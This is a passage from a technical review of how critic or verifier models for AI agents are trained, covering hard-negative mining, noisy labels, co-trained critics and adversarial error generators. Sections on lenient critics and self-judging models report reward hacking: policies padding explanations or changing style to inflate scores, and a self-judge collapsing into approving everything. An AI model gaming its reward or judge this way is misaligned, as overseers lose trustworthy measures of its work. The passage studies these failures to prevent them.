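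Small checkers can also relabel or remove too many negatives. In *ARHN* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter language model moved 3.1 negatives per query to the positives and removed another 3.9. A 32-billion-parameter version moved 1.6 and removed 2.2, and retrieval models trained on its data performed better. The smaller model was probably discarding useful hard negatives.

Requiring two checks to agree is safer only if they make different mistakes. Every genuine mistake in a mined set has already misled the first critic, so a second model with similar weaknesses will accept many of the same actions and remove them as mislabelled. If the second check in the worked example removed 60% of the genuine mistakes instead of 10%, 39% of the remaining set would still be mislabelled, and only 19 genuine mistakes would be left. Adding more judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which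 nine leading models were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

Correcting a mislabelled negative seems better than deleting it. Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o mini flag suspicious negatives and the more accurate GPT-4o confirm them. They trained a small retrieval model on each version of the data and scored its ranking quality from 0 to 1 on seven collections it hadn't trained on.

| Treatment of mislabelled negatives | Average score |
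|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.425 |
| Whole query removed | 0.423 |
| Mislabelled passages removed | 0.431 |
| Mislabelled passages relabelled as relevant | 0.445 |

The same approach should also work for critics, though this experiment didn't test one. Critics trained on demonstrations lack examples of correct actions that differ from the recording, and valid alternatives with corrected labels provide them.

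### Soft labels

Researchers can give a doubtful negative a label between 0 and 1 instead of deciding whether to keep it. Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the critic's raw score is p − y, where p is the critic's predicted probability that the action is valid and y is the label. For an action with p = 0.9, a label of 0 gives a gradient of 0.9. A label of 0.46, the chance that the action is mislabelled in the worked example, gives 0.44. This lowers the scores of valid alternatives less, but the critic also learns less from real mistakes. If it can't tell the two apart, it ends up scoring both at 0.46.

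Gupta and Joshi describe a reinforcement learning study that favours this approach. Only 25% to 39% of the answers its checker accepted were correct. Using the checker's verdicts to weight votes still beat simple majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, while using them to discard answers made the results worse. Soft labels aren't always the safer choice, however. For critics trained on continuation labels, hard labels did much better than soft ones after filtering.

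### Labelling with information the critic won't see

A labeller can be more accurate than the critic because it has more information. In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this idea to train critics for customer-service agents. They ran an agent five times on each of 500 retail tasks. A group of language models, with access to information such as the correct sequence of actions, then checked every action for invented facts, broken rules and wrong tools. The critic learned to reproduce their verdicts and reasons from only the conversation so far, the proposed action, and the agent's tools and rules.

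Some labels may depend on facts the critic cannot know. Suppose an agent offers to refund the black sweater because the customer hasn't yet mentioned that the striped one is faulty. A labeller that knows the right outcome might wrongly reject the offer, even though it is sensible given what the critic knows. Saeidi and colleagues define a valid action as one that the information at that step supports, which should prevent such labels if the labelling models follow the definition.

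Their critics rejected far fewer correct actions than GPT-4.1, which was prompted but not specially trained. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct action in 46.8% of all its judgments, compared with 13.6% for a trained critic with 4 billion parameters and 11.4% for one with 8 billion. As a share of correct actions alone, these rejections work out at 66%, 18% and 15%.

These false rejections hurt performance. An agent completed 31.7% of tasks without a critic but only 22.8% with GPT-4.1 as its critic. With the two trained critics, it completed 31.8% and 30.4%, so they didn't raise its success in a single run. But they made it more consistent, increasing the share of tasks it completed in all four runs from 11.5% to 15.9% and 19.5%. The comparison doesn't show how much the extra information helped, because it includes no critic trained on labels made without that information.

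## Critics and policies that train each other

A critic changes the mistakes it will later have to judge. When the critic picks the best of several proposals or supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy makes fewer of the mistakes the critic catches, but the ones the critic misses remain.

Of the 100 proposed taps on the sweater page, 46 were wrong. A critic that accepts anything scored above 0.5 would catch the 33 taps on the cart icon and "Back", or 72% of the mistakes. Suppose that training against this critic removes those 33 taps and changes nothing else. Only 13 of the remaining 67 taps are wrong, so the policy's error rate falls from 46% to 19%. But the critic accepts all 13, so its catch rate falls from 72% to zero even though the critic itself hasn't changed.

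A critic is called stale when it no longer fits the policy's mistakes. The obvious remedy is to collect failures from the new policy and retrain the critic on them, as *UI-Genie* did over three rounds and *GAIA* did in its second round.

### One full round

A complete round, with an outside check wherever one is useful, looks like this:

1. The current policy attempts a set of tasks, with or without the critic's help.
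2. An outside check, such as a test suite, a known answer or the final state of an app, labels the attempts.
3. The current critic scores the failures, and researchers keep those it accepted. A second outside check removes correct attempts from this set.
4. The critic trains on the remaining failures, on right examples, and on some failures from earlier rounds.
5. Researchers test the new critic on fresh attempts, again labelled by the outside check.
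6. The policy trains with the critic's scores as its reward, or on attempts that the critic approved.
7. The outside check measures how often the new policy succeeds, and the next round begins.

Without the check in step 2, the labels come from the same models that are being trained. If step 7 omits the check, researchers see only the critic's scores, which can rise while the policy gets worse. Step 4 includes old failures because a policy may return to an earlier mistake once the critic can no longer recognise it.

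### Keeping the critic current

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents' mistakes change during training on online shopping, simulated household chores, simulated science experiments and search questions. They collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training, had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe the cause of each failure, and mapped the descriptions by similarity. On the shopping and search tasks, the failures from each stage formed fairly compact clusters that moved as training went on. On the household and science tasks, the stages overlapped more, but the most common failures still changed.

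Their system, ECHO, trains the critic alongside the policy. An external reward scores an attempt from 0 to 1. The critic then writes eight critiques of the attempt, and the policy tries again with each of them. If the score was s₀ before a critique and s₁ after it, the critic's reward is

r = ln[(1.1 − s₀) / (1.1 − s₁)]

Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 gives the critic a reward of 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives 0.29. The larger reward keeps the critic learning when the policy's remaining mistakes are small. Replacing the formula with the plain difference in scores lowered the shopping result from 90.0 to 86.7.

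Li and colleagues also repeated the training with a frozen critic. These are the scores for a policy with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Shopping | Household | Science | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 |
| With a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| With a critic trained alongside | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 |

On the household and science tasks, the frozen critic was worse than none. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, this happened only on the science tasks.

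These results are weaker evidence of staleness than they look, because the frozen critic seems to have been the original model, with no training as a critic. The table therefore mostly shows that training a critic is better than not training one. A direct test would train the critic and then freeze it. The training curves are more informative. On the shopping tasks, the policy with the frozen critic did well early but fell behind later, as one would expect if the critic's advice suited only the early mistakes.

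*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. After a failed attempt, the critic writes a critique and the solver tries again. The critic's reward is 1 if the new attempt succeeds, and otherwise it is the increase in the environment's score.

The solver must eventually manage without critiques, so the method removes the critique from the prompt before training on the improved attempt. It also multiplies the training signal for each token by

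w = π(token | task) / π(token | task, critique)

where π is the solver's probability for that token. If the solver gives a token a probability of 0.6 with the critique but only 0.06 without it, the weight is 0.1. The solver therefore learns mostly from the parts of the new attempt that it might have produced by itself.

A 4-billion-parameter solver trained together with its critic averaged 57.0% over six sets of agent tasks, compared with 49.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But Critique-GRPO, an earlier method that also trains on critiques but doesn't train the critic, reached 55.9%. With 8 billion parameters, it trailed by 1.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from having critiques, and updating the critic along with the solver added little.

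Lin and colleagues also kept the finished 8-billion-parameter solver fixed and changed only the critic. On household tasks, the solver's success rate rose from 90.5% without a critique to 95.0% with its own critic and 94.5% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter critic. On shopping tasks, it rose from 76.0% to 78.5% with its own critic and 80.0% with the larger one. The small critic did nearly as well as the large one with much shorter critiques. Some of the improvement must come from having a second attempt, and the comparison doesn't include the small critic before training.

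In both systems, the critic gives advice on attempts that the environment has already scored. It can be good at this without being able to tell a right attempt from a wrong one.

### Opponents that produce failures on purpose

Researchers can also train a second model to make mistakes that the critic will accept. This resembles *REFORM*'s search for a critic's errors, except that the second model learns from each round. An early example is a 2024 prover-verifier game by Kirchner and colleagues, in which a strong model wrote solutions for a weaker verifier to score. The game was meant to make the solutions easier to follow, but the strong model performed worse.

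*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets up a similar game with single steps of mathematics. A "sneaky generator" takes a correct step and rewrites it with an error. To check that the error is real, another model finishes the solution several times from each version. The pair counts only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and none from the altered step do. The critic then judges the altered step. If it catches the error, it earns 1 and the generator loses 1. If it misses, the rewards are reversed. The critic also judges correct steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

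This is continuation labelling with a stricter rule. If an alteration were harmless and left the chance of success at 75%, all four endings would fail only 0.4% of the time, so few correct steps should be labelled wrong. The rule also discards every error that the completing model sometimes repairs, so the critic is not trained on these errors, which ordinary continuation labels tend to mark as right.

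The generator was weaker than the critic at first, and training both for one round widened the gap. Chen and colleagues therefore had the improved generator play against the original critic in the second round, which gave closer games and better training data. Over the whole process, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K. People had labelled the steps in both tests, so the improvement wasn't limited to planted errors. However, these figures compare the critic with its earlier version, so they include the benefit of extra training of any kind. Both models also started from the human labels in PRM800K.

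In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025), a generator alters solution steps, and a program labels them by comparing their text, nouns and numbers, and order of operations with a reference solution. The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the critic accepts, 0 for a wrong step that the critic catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. Half of the critic's training data consists of correct steps, and the other half comes from current and past versions of the generator.

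The weakness is the program's false rejections. If the generator writes a correct step in an unusual way, the program may mark it wrong while the critic rightly accepts it, and the generator then earns the full reward of 1. The generator can therefore learn to produce correct steps that the program mislabels, which would concentrate wrong labels in the critic's training data, as mining does.

The method still worked well on some tests. With a critic guiding GPT-OSS-120B, the results were:

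| Guidance | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five answers, no critic | 84.4 | 62.8 | 83.9 |
| Critic trained on data from tree search | 91.6 | 69.1 | 84.3 |
| "Hard Neg." critic | 91.2 | 69.5 | 79.2 |
| Critic trained against the generator | 91.4 | 70.3 | 89.4 |

The critics shared a base model. The "Hard Neg." critic presumably trained on a fixed set of hard negatives, which would make it the most relevant control. Training against a generator made almost no difference on MATH-500, whose problems resemble the training data. It produced a large gain on OlympiadBench, where the "Hard Neg." critic did worse than majority voting. This fits the idea that a changing generator exposes the critic to a wider range of errors.

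Juneja and colleagues also prove that this kind of training converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing only its own behavior. The proof assumes that training adjusts each model's behavior directly, whereas real training adjusts a network's parameters. The researchers don't claim that their models reached the equilibrium.

Errors from a game seem to be harder to spot. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025), five models tried to correct errors from three versions of a generator. They had the most trouble with the version trained in a game against a model that diagnosed its errors, and the least with the version trained without an opponent. But errors that are hard to correct aren't necessarily typical of those a policy would make by itself.

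#### Near-successes from a failure agent

*Co-Evolving Agents* (Jung, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy instead of a critic, using direct preference optimisation. This loss has the same form as *PRISM*'s pairwise loss, but uses the policy's log-probabilities relative to a reference model in place of a critic's scores.

One method pairs the agent being improved with a "failure agent". The environment gives every attempt a reward from 0 to 1, and anything below 1 counts as a failure. The failure agent trains only on pairs of failures and learns to prefer the one with the higher reward, so it increasingly produces attempts that almost succeed. One task was to buy a machine-washable curtain of a certain size for under $60. In an ordinary failed attempt, the agent bought an early search result without checking whether it was washable, and earned 0.50. The failure agent checked the material,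 size and price, and earned 0.75.

The main agent trains on expert attempts paired with failures, and on better failures paired with worse ones. With Llama 2 7B, it scored 66.7 on the shopping tasks, compared with 63.0 for ETO, an earlier method that pairs expert attempts with the agent's own failures. On unfamiliar kinds of science tasks, it scored 62.0 and ETO scored 55.5. To check whether the second model's extra parameters explained the gain, Jung and colleagues replaced the failure agent with another agent trained to succeed. The shopping score fell to 62.8.

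This control rules out parameter count as the explanation, but it doesn't show that near-successes were responsible. On the shopping tasks, 25.0% of the failure agent's attempts were failures with a reward of at least 0.6, hardly more than ETO's 22.7%. The pairs of failures may have mattered more. They teach the agent to distinguish degrees of failure, and neither comparison seems to have included them. Jung and colleagues' explanation is more convincing on the science tasks, where near-successes rose from 5.4% to 14.1%.

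#### A critic smaller than its opponent

Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, trained a generator to imitate the written reasoning of one family of models, and a critic to tell the imitations from the originals. The first critic, which was smaller than the generator, learned shortcuts within a few hundred steps. It scored well on held-out pairs but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Wang then used a critic at least as large as the generator and trained the two against each other for five rounds. Imitations that fooled the critic became its new training data, and the rest became negative examples for the generator.

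Wang gives no figures for the failed critic, which judged authenticity instead of correctness, so this is only one researcher's observation. It is still a useful warning about step 5 of the round, because a shortcut that works on the training pairs will also work on held-out pairs from the same generator.

### When the loop has no outside check

A critic built from the policy's own model may make the same mistakes as the policy. If the model misreads "solid black" as "mostly black", the policy will tap "Buy Now" under the striped sweater and the critic will approve the tap. Running the critic again won't help, because it will misread the words in the same way.

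In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in which one model both answers and judges. The tasks were instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". The judge answers Yes or No for each requirement, and the reward is the share of Yes verdicts. As training continued, the reward rose but the model got worse at the task. Its score on IFEval, a program-graded test of instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge comes to approve almost everything.

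They give two causes. The first is the shared blind spots. The second comes from using one set of parameters for both roles. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and v(y) the model's own verdict on it. The expected reward is

J = Σ π(y) v(y)

with the sum over all possible answers. Training can raise J by moving probability towards answers with good verdicts, or by making the verdicts more generous. With a separate, fixed judge, only the first is possible.

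Using a fixed copy of the original model as the judge therefore removes the second cause. With this judge, the model's IFEval score was 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began, so the model neither collapsed nor improved. A separate judge with 20 billion parameters, using the same lists of requirements, raised the score to 82.4%. This difference is consistent with the model and its copy sharing blind spots, but the larger judge may also have been better at judging.

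To stabilise the shared model, Dash and colleagues trained it on examples with known verdicts and on its own recent answers when repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They also penalised Yes verdicts on answers that failed overall. With eight verdicts per requirement, the IFEval score reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a gain of about 3 points. This required labelled examples from outside the loop.

### Policies that exploit lenient critics

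A separate critic prevents the policy from changing the verdicts directly, but the policy can still find answers that the critic overrates. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on competition mathematics, using scores from step-level critics as the reward. The scores rose above 0.9, but fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. They attribute 43% of the increase in reward to changes in style.

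Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a setting where they could compute the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, by naming the features of the request that determined the decision. Because the rules are small programs, the researchers could work out which features mattered.

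One lenient verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

Random errors could do about as much damage. When the verifier had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, the true score fell to 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another. But the noisy verifier's scores ended below the true ones, which would make a researcher suspicious, while the lenient verifier gave near-perfect scores. For the same amount of ranking error reaching training, lenient verifiers did about 2.3 times as much harm as strict ones.

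The size of the damage is uncertain. The lenient verifier lowered the true score by about 0.22 points in the original experiments, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten further runs with different software and models. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend testing a verifier before training by counting how often it prefers the worse of two answers. A language-model judge that passed this test did no measurable harm in the one run that used it.

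### Labels from the environment

The usual reply to worries about circular training is that the environment supplies the labels. *Agentic Routing* (2026), a report on choosing between models during a task, describes its labels as "supplied by the environment rather than by the router itself". Even if a policy and critic both give the striped sweater a very high score, a check of the final order will mark the purchase as a failure if that sweater is the wrong one. *ECHO*, *ICRL* and *Co-Evolving Agents* all rely on outcomes of this kind.

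Even when the outcome is judged from outside the training loop, other parts of the loop can still depend on the model being trained. In *CUA-Master*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a computer-use agent over several rounds. In each round, an annotating model found tasks in instructional videos, combined them into new ones, helped to write the programs that check them, and diagnosed failed attempts. When the annotating model was the previous round's agent, the next agent improved, but the gains were "relatively limited", and stronger annotating models led to larger gains. The tasks ran in real software, but an agent that writes its own tasks and checks may leave out whatever it doesn't understand.

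The environment's reward can also be wrong. Li and colleagues warn that *ECHO* trains the policy and the critic on the same external reward, so a biased reward would mislead both. A fixed, imperfect answer checker also becomes less reliable when it rejects answers as the policy improves, because a growing share of the rejected answers are correct. The second check in step 3 therefore matters more in later rounds.

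## Whether self-mined hard negatives improve the decision boundary

Mining hard negatives is worthwhile only if the resulting critic separates near misses from correct actions better than a critic trained on ordinary failures. Most published results can't show whether it does, because they are broader measures, such as the critic's overall accuracy or the agent's success rate.

### What a better boundary looks like in measurements

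Suppose a test contains 1,000 right actions, 900 easy mistakes such as tapping "Back", and 100 near misses such as tapping "Buy Now" under the striped sweater. Two critics get these results:

| | Old critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted (of 1,000) | 920 | 890 |
| Easy mistakes rejected (of 900) | 882 | 882 |
| Near misses rejected (of 100) | 40 | 70 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.1% | 92.1% |

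Overall accuracy doesn't show the change. The higher count of rejected near misses doesn't prove that the boundary improved either, since the new critic may just be stricter. Lowering every score a little would also reject more near misses, along with more right actions. A test on pairs can distinguish a better boundary from a stricter critic. Each pair contains a right action and a near miss from the same screen, and the test measures how often the right action scores higher. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the result. The critic should also do as well as before on easy mistakes.

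The critic's scores should also be calibrated, so that about 80% of the actions it scores near 0.8 are right. Mining upsets calibration by changing the proportions of right and wrong examples. In the earlier example, where the training set kept only a quarter of the right taps, multiplying the critic's odds by four would raise its scores from 0.5 back to 0.8. This correction works only if researchers dropped examples regardless of how they looked. Mining drops the failures that look wrong, so different kinds of action need different corrections.

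Finally, the gains should hold as N grows in best-of-N, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a rare mistake that the critic overrates. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on a critic that chooses among a robot's possible movements. In one simulated task, the robot succeeded 89.5% of the time without the critic's selection, 92.0% when the critic chose from 32 movements, and 91.6% when it chose from 128. The gain held with the larger pool but did not increase.

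Existing critics could improve a lot on near misses. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that use software tools, each with a good run and a worse one. Most of the runs are unaltered, but some of the worse ones are deliberate near misses. To make these, they edited the agent's text in a high-scoring run, for instance so that it relied on a constraint the user had since changed, but kept the tool calls and results the same.

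The best of 21 critics picked the good run 70.0% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. On the 73 hardest pairs with several rounds of conversation, the best score was 68.8%. GPT-5 scored 83.9% on the easier single-round planning tasks but only 45.8% on those 73 pairs. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 6 points, so GPT-5 was probably guessing rather than systematically preferring the worse run.

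These scores may even be too high. A panel of language models labeled the cases, and Wang and colleagues discarded those that remained ambiguous, so the closest calls are probably missing. The main results also group the pairs by task type and complexity rather than by how similar the two runs are, so they mix near misses with more obvious failures.

### Why accuracy and task success can mislead

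A critic can predict which runs will succeed and still be bad at choosing actions. If an agent usually succeeds in one shopping app and fails in another, a critic can separate successful runs from failed ones quite well by giving 0.9 to every action in the first app and 0.2 to every action in the second. But it can't choose between two taps on the same screen, because both get the same score.

Ankile and colleagues met this problem when they tried to pick the best critic from recordings alone. The recordings contained the outcome of the movement the robot made, but not of the alternatives. A critic could therefore score well by telling easy starting positions from hard ones. Different measures favoured different critics, and the three candidates they then tested on one task each succeeded in 36 of 50 robot trials. Longer training could also make a critic look better than it was. One critic's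 AUC rose to 1.000 on recordings it had trained on but fell from 0.943 to 0.897 on a set it hadn't seen.

Task success has the opposite weakness, because many things besides the critic affect it. The full robot system's success rate was 10 to 34 percentage points higher than a standard imitation method's on three real tasks. But the system also started its training runs from different positions and recorded extra demonstrations, so the difference is weak evidence about the critic. Similarly, the additional training data could explain the agents' gains in *GAIA*'s second round.

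### The control that is needed

In a convincing experiment, researchers would train two critics from the same model, on the same correct examples and for the same number of steps. One critic would also train on, say, 10,000 failures that an earlier critic had scored highly, and the other on 10,000 failures drawn at random from the same large pool. The researchers would then test both on near misses chosen without using either critic's scores and labeled without the rule used to label the pool. People could label these cases, or the researchers could carry out each action and see whether the task can still succeed.

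The independent labels matter because a critic that has learned the rule's mistakes will do well on a test labeled by the same rule. *UI-Genie*'s test had this weakness, and none of its experiments removed the hard negatives.

Mining hard negatives concentrates wrong labels, so if the mined set produced a worse critic, the cause could be either the hard examples themselves or the wrong labels. The experiment therefore needs two versions. One would use labels that people have checked, to test whether training on hard examples improves the critic more than training on ordinary ones, and the other would use automatic labels, to test whether mining is worthwhile in practice.

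The test also needs roughly 1,100 pairs per critic to reliably detect an improvement from 75% to 80%, or fewer if both critics judge the same pairs.

*OS-Oracle* used equal numbers of negatives, but it compared rule-made errors with actions that GPT-4o had rejected. Lightman and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared selecting convincing wrong answers with uniform sampling in mathematics, because their step labels didn't come from the selection rule. They measured how often the new critic picked a solution with the right final answer. Their result is good evidence that selection reduces the number of labels needed, but it doesn't show whether the critic became better at judging near misses in particular.

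### What contrastive learning predicts

Contrastive learning, which trains models by comparing examples, has the most developed theory of hard negatives. Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, choose negatives by a rule with adjustable hardness. They apply it to the similarity between examples, but the same rule works with a critic's raw score s. It draws each failure with a probability proportional to

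(how common the failure is) · e^(βs)

With β = 0, the rule draws failures at random. With β = 0.5, it is 19 times as likely to pick a failure that the critic scores at 0.95 as an equally common one scored at 0.05. With β = 1, it is 361 times as likely.

The theory requires the negatives to be truly wrong. Robinson and colleagues had no labels to guarantee this, so they estimated how much the correct examples hidden among the negatives contributed to the loss and subtracted it, much as the loss for positive and unlabelled data does. Even with this correction, a larger β did not always give a better model.

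Some contrastive losses emphasise hard negatives without any mining. Banerjee (2026), in *CWM*, trains a critic of actions with a loss called InfoNCE:

L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the score of a right action, the sᵢ are the scores of several wrong ones, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss pushes each wrong action down in proportion to e^(sᵢ/τ). With Banerjee's τ of 0.6, a wrong action that scores 2.4 points above another gets 55 times the push. With τ = 0.1, practically all of the push goes to the highest-scoring wrong action.

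Training lowers the score of the highest-scoring negative the most. This is useful if that action is a near miss and harmful if it is a correct action mislabelled as wrong. If 5% of negatives are mislabelled at random, a group of 16 negatives has a 56% chance of containing at least one correct action. A good critic will tend to score that action highest, so training will lower its score more than those of the actual errors.

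InfoNCE also depends only on differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score in a group leaves the loss unchanged, so a critic can learn to rank actions perfectly without learning a score threshold that separates right actions from wrong ones. Such a critic suits best-of-N, but a system that rejects every action below a fixed score would first have to calibrate the critic's scores.

Negatives that are too hard can also make a model collapse. Under the pairwise loss −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), a critic that gives both actions the same score has a loss of 0.69, while one that prefers the wrong action by 1 point has a loss of 1.31. A critic trained only on pairs it gets wrong can therefore lower its loss by making all its scores more alike, which erases distinctions it had already learned. In an extreme case, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) warned in *FaceNet*, a face-recognition system,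 that using the hardest negatives early in training could make the model give every face the same output. They instead used negatives that were close to the reference face but no closer than the correct match. Agrawal and colleagues took a similar precaution in *PRISM* by removing every pair in which the existing critic preferred the negative.

Hard negatives should help when their labels are right, the critic can detect how they differ from correct actions, and easier examples remain in the training set. If a shrunken screenshot makes two sweaters look identical, training the critic to give the wrong sweater's "Buy Now" button a lower score will also lower the score of the right one.

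### Comparisons between critics

Banerjee tested InfoNCE in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The critic, based on Qwen2.5-7B, has to rank an action that works above others that don't. It trained on about 8,000 situation-action pairs, with 16 negatives for each right action. The negatives came from logs of earlier interactions and included actions that had no effect, actions the simulator had refused, and actions borrowed from other tasks. A second critic trained on the same data with ordinary cross-entropy.

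The table shows how often each critic ranked the right action first, calculated from the published percentages.

| Wrong actions in the test | Cases | Untrained model | Cross-entropy | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused by the simulator | 225 | 155 | 220 | 220 |
| Borrowed from other tasks | 306 | 263 | 282 | 292 |
| Right action with one word changed | 74 | 36 | 64 | 69 |

As one would hope, InfoNCE did better on the closer negatives and no worse on the easier ones. But its advantage on one-word changes, which Banerjee treats as the main result, is only five cases. Even if InfoNCE corrected five of the other critic's errors and made no new ones, a standard sign test would give p = 0.06.

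The experiment also compares two losses using the same hard negatives, so it can't show whether random negatives would have done as well. Banerjee didn't use a critic's scores to find the hard negatives, either. Perhaps the most relevant result is how much both critics improved over the untrained model on one-word changes, although their training included none. Training on logged failures evidently carried over to mistakes that are closer to correct.

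Some of these mistakes may not be impossible actions. One of Banerjee's examples changes "heat the water" to "cool the water", but water can usually be cooled too. The label seems to depend on what the task requires, although the critic is supposed to judge what is physically possible.

In a further test, the critics ranked every action available at each step of unfamiliar tasks. The expert's action came first 15.3% of the time with InfoNCE and 19.3% with cross-entropy, and it was among the top ten about half the time with either. Banerjee emphasises the gap between the expert's action and the best-scoring alternative. The expert's action trailed by 2.39 points on average with InfoNCE and by 3.96 with cross-entropy, but the cross-entropy critic's scores were more spread out, which would widen this gap. All the available actions were possible, so the test measured agreement with the expert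 and not the skill the critics were trained for.

Ankile and colleagues varied the training data for their critic, a value model that scores the robot's next few movements given its current situation. They trained the standard version on all the collected data, including failed runs. They trained another version only on a human operator's movements in successful runs, which made up 19% of the data for one simulated task and 28% for the other. Both versions trained for the same number of steps and chose among 32 movements proposed by the same policy. Each result is an average over five training runs.

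| Placing a square nut on a peg | No critic | Critic trained on all data | Critic trained on human successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in a fixed place | about 95.9% | 96.25% | 95.15% |
| Nut and peg in widely varying places | about 86.2% | 85.80% | 85.00% |

The critic that had seen failures was slightly better on both tasks, and on the first task the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. But neither critic was clearly better than having no critic. Ankile and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute any benefit from the critic's choices to the non-human data.

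This is weak evidence against hard negatives, because the extra data included the robot's successes as well as its failures, and nobody had selected the failures for being convincing. In the first task, the policy already succeeded so often that a critic had little to correct. A related experiment at an earlier stage varied how often the critic trained on each kind of data, and more exposure to failures again made no visible difference. The success rate was 93.80% with a training mix that favoured human successes, 93.95% with one that favoured failures and runs needing human help, and 93.80% with no preference.

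### Near misses and fresh negatives in policy training

Two other experiments from 2026 better isolate the effect of changing the negatives, but neither trains a critic. They show what helps a model produce right answers, which may differ from what helps a model recognise them.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Each problem came with two correct solutions from a larger model, to which the researchers added one wrong solution of varying type. A near-correct solution was mostly valid but had a local error, while a clearly invalid one had unsupported or incoherent reasoning. The trained model answered each test question 32 times.

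| Wrong solution added | Answers correct | Questions solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16% | 66.69% |
| Clearly invalid | 42.64% | 62.66% |
| Near-correct | 45.18% | 70.61% |

Adding near misses helped on all four sets of test questions, while adding the same number of clearly invalid solutions hurt on all four, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. With the default mix of wrong solutions, adding one per problem raised the share of correct answers to 44.56%, but adding a second lowered it to 44.11%.

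The comparison uses one training run per condition, and the variation between runs reported for the main experiment is not a reliable estimate of the noise. On one test set, with 960 answers to 30 questions, the reported standard deviation is 0.06 points, which means that five separately trained models differed by about one correct answer. Random sampling of the answers alone should produce far more variation.

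The harm from clearly invalid solutions may also be specific to this training method. Cheng and colleagues use the loss

[log(π/π₀) − r/b + log Z]²

where π is the probability that the model gives to a solution, π₀ is its probability before training, r is the solution's reward, b is a constant and Z depends only on the problem. For every solution with a reward of 0, the loss is smallest when π/π₀ = 1/Z. It therefore asks for the same proportional reduction whether the solution was a tempting near miss or nonsense. A critic trained with cross-entropy largely ignores negatives it already rejects, so obvious failures should do it less harm.

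The researchers manually sorted near-correct solutions from clearly invalid ones. The experiment supports using near misses but doesn't show that a confidence score can find them.

*PolicyLong* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hard negatives should be updated as the model trains. The study trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to use long documents. Each training text mixed passages that helped the model predict later words with similar passages that served as hard negatives. The fixed version chose all passages once, using the original model. The refreshed version chose them again with the current model at each of four stages. Some versions also raised the difficulty threshold for choosing passages as training went on.

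The table gives average scores on RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, at the two longest lengths.

| Choice of passages | Without hard negatives | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 66.66 | 67.46 |
| Refreshed | 67.14 | 67.56 |
| Fixed, rising difficulty | 66.88 | 67.91 |
| Refreshed, rising difficulty | 67.12 | 68.53 |

Hard negatives helped in all four rows, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Refreshing also helped each time, but it renewed the helpful passages along with the negatives. If the fresh negatives themselves helped, refreshing should have added more in the right-hand column. It did with rising difficulty (0.62 points against 0.24) but not without it (0.10 against 0.48). Averaged over the two, refreshing added 0.36 points in both columns, so the experiment provides no evidence that refreshing the negatives mattered in itself.

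The negatives in Jia and colleagues' experiment also differ from those a critic needs. The model only learns to predict text while irrelevant passages surround the useful ones, and it never labels a passage as wrong. Since the method picks negatives by similarity alone, some may contain the same useful information as the passage they resemble.

### Comparison with human labels

Critics trained on human labels show what can be achieved when the labels are fairly reliable. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, trained Scout, a critic with only 4 billion parameters, to find the first mistake in long runs by coding and computer-use agents. They used 1,904 runs in which people had verified the label of every step, or roughly 60,000 step labels if the runs were of typical length. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reasoning for the training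 examples after seeing the labels, and the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the same verdicts.

Rahman and colleagues also chose a reward that discourages a lopsided boundary. For a failed run, most of the reward is the share of correct steps that the critic accepts multiplied by the share of wrong steps that it catches. A critic that accepts everything scores zero on this product, but would score 0.5 if the two shares were averaged.

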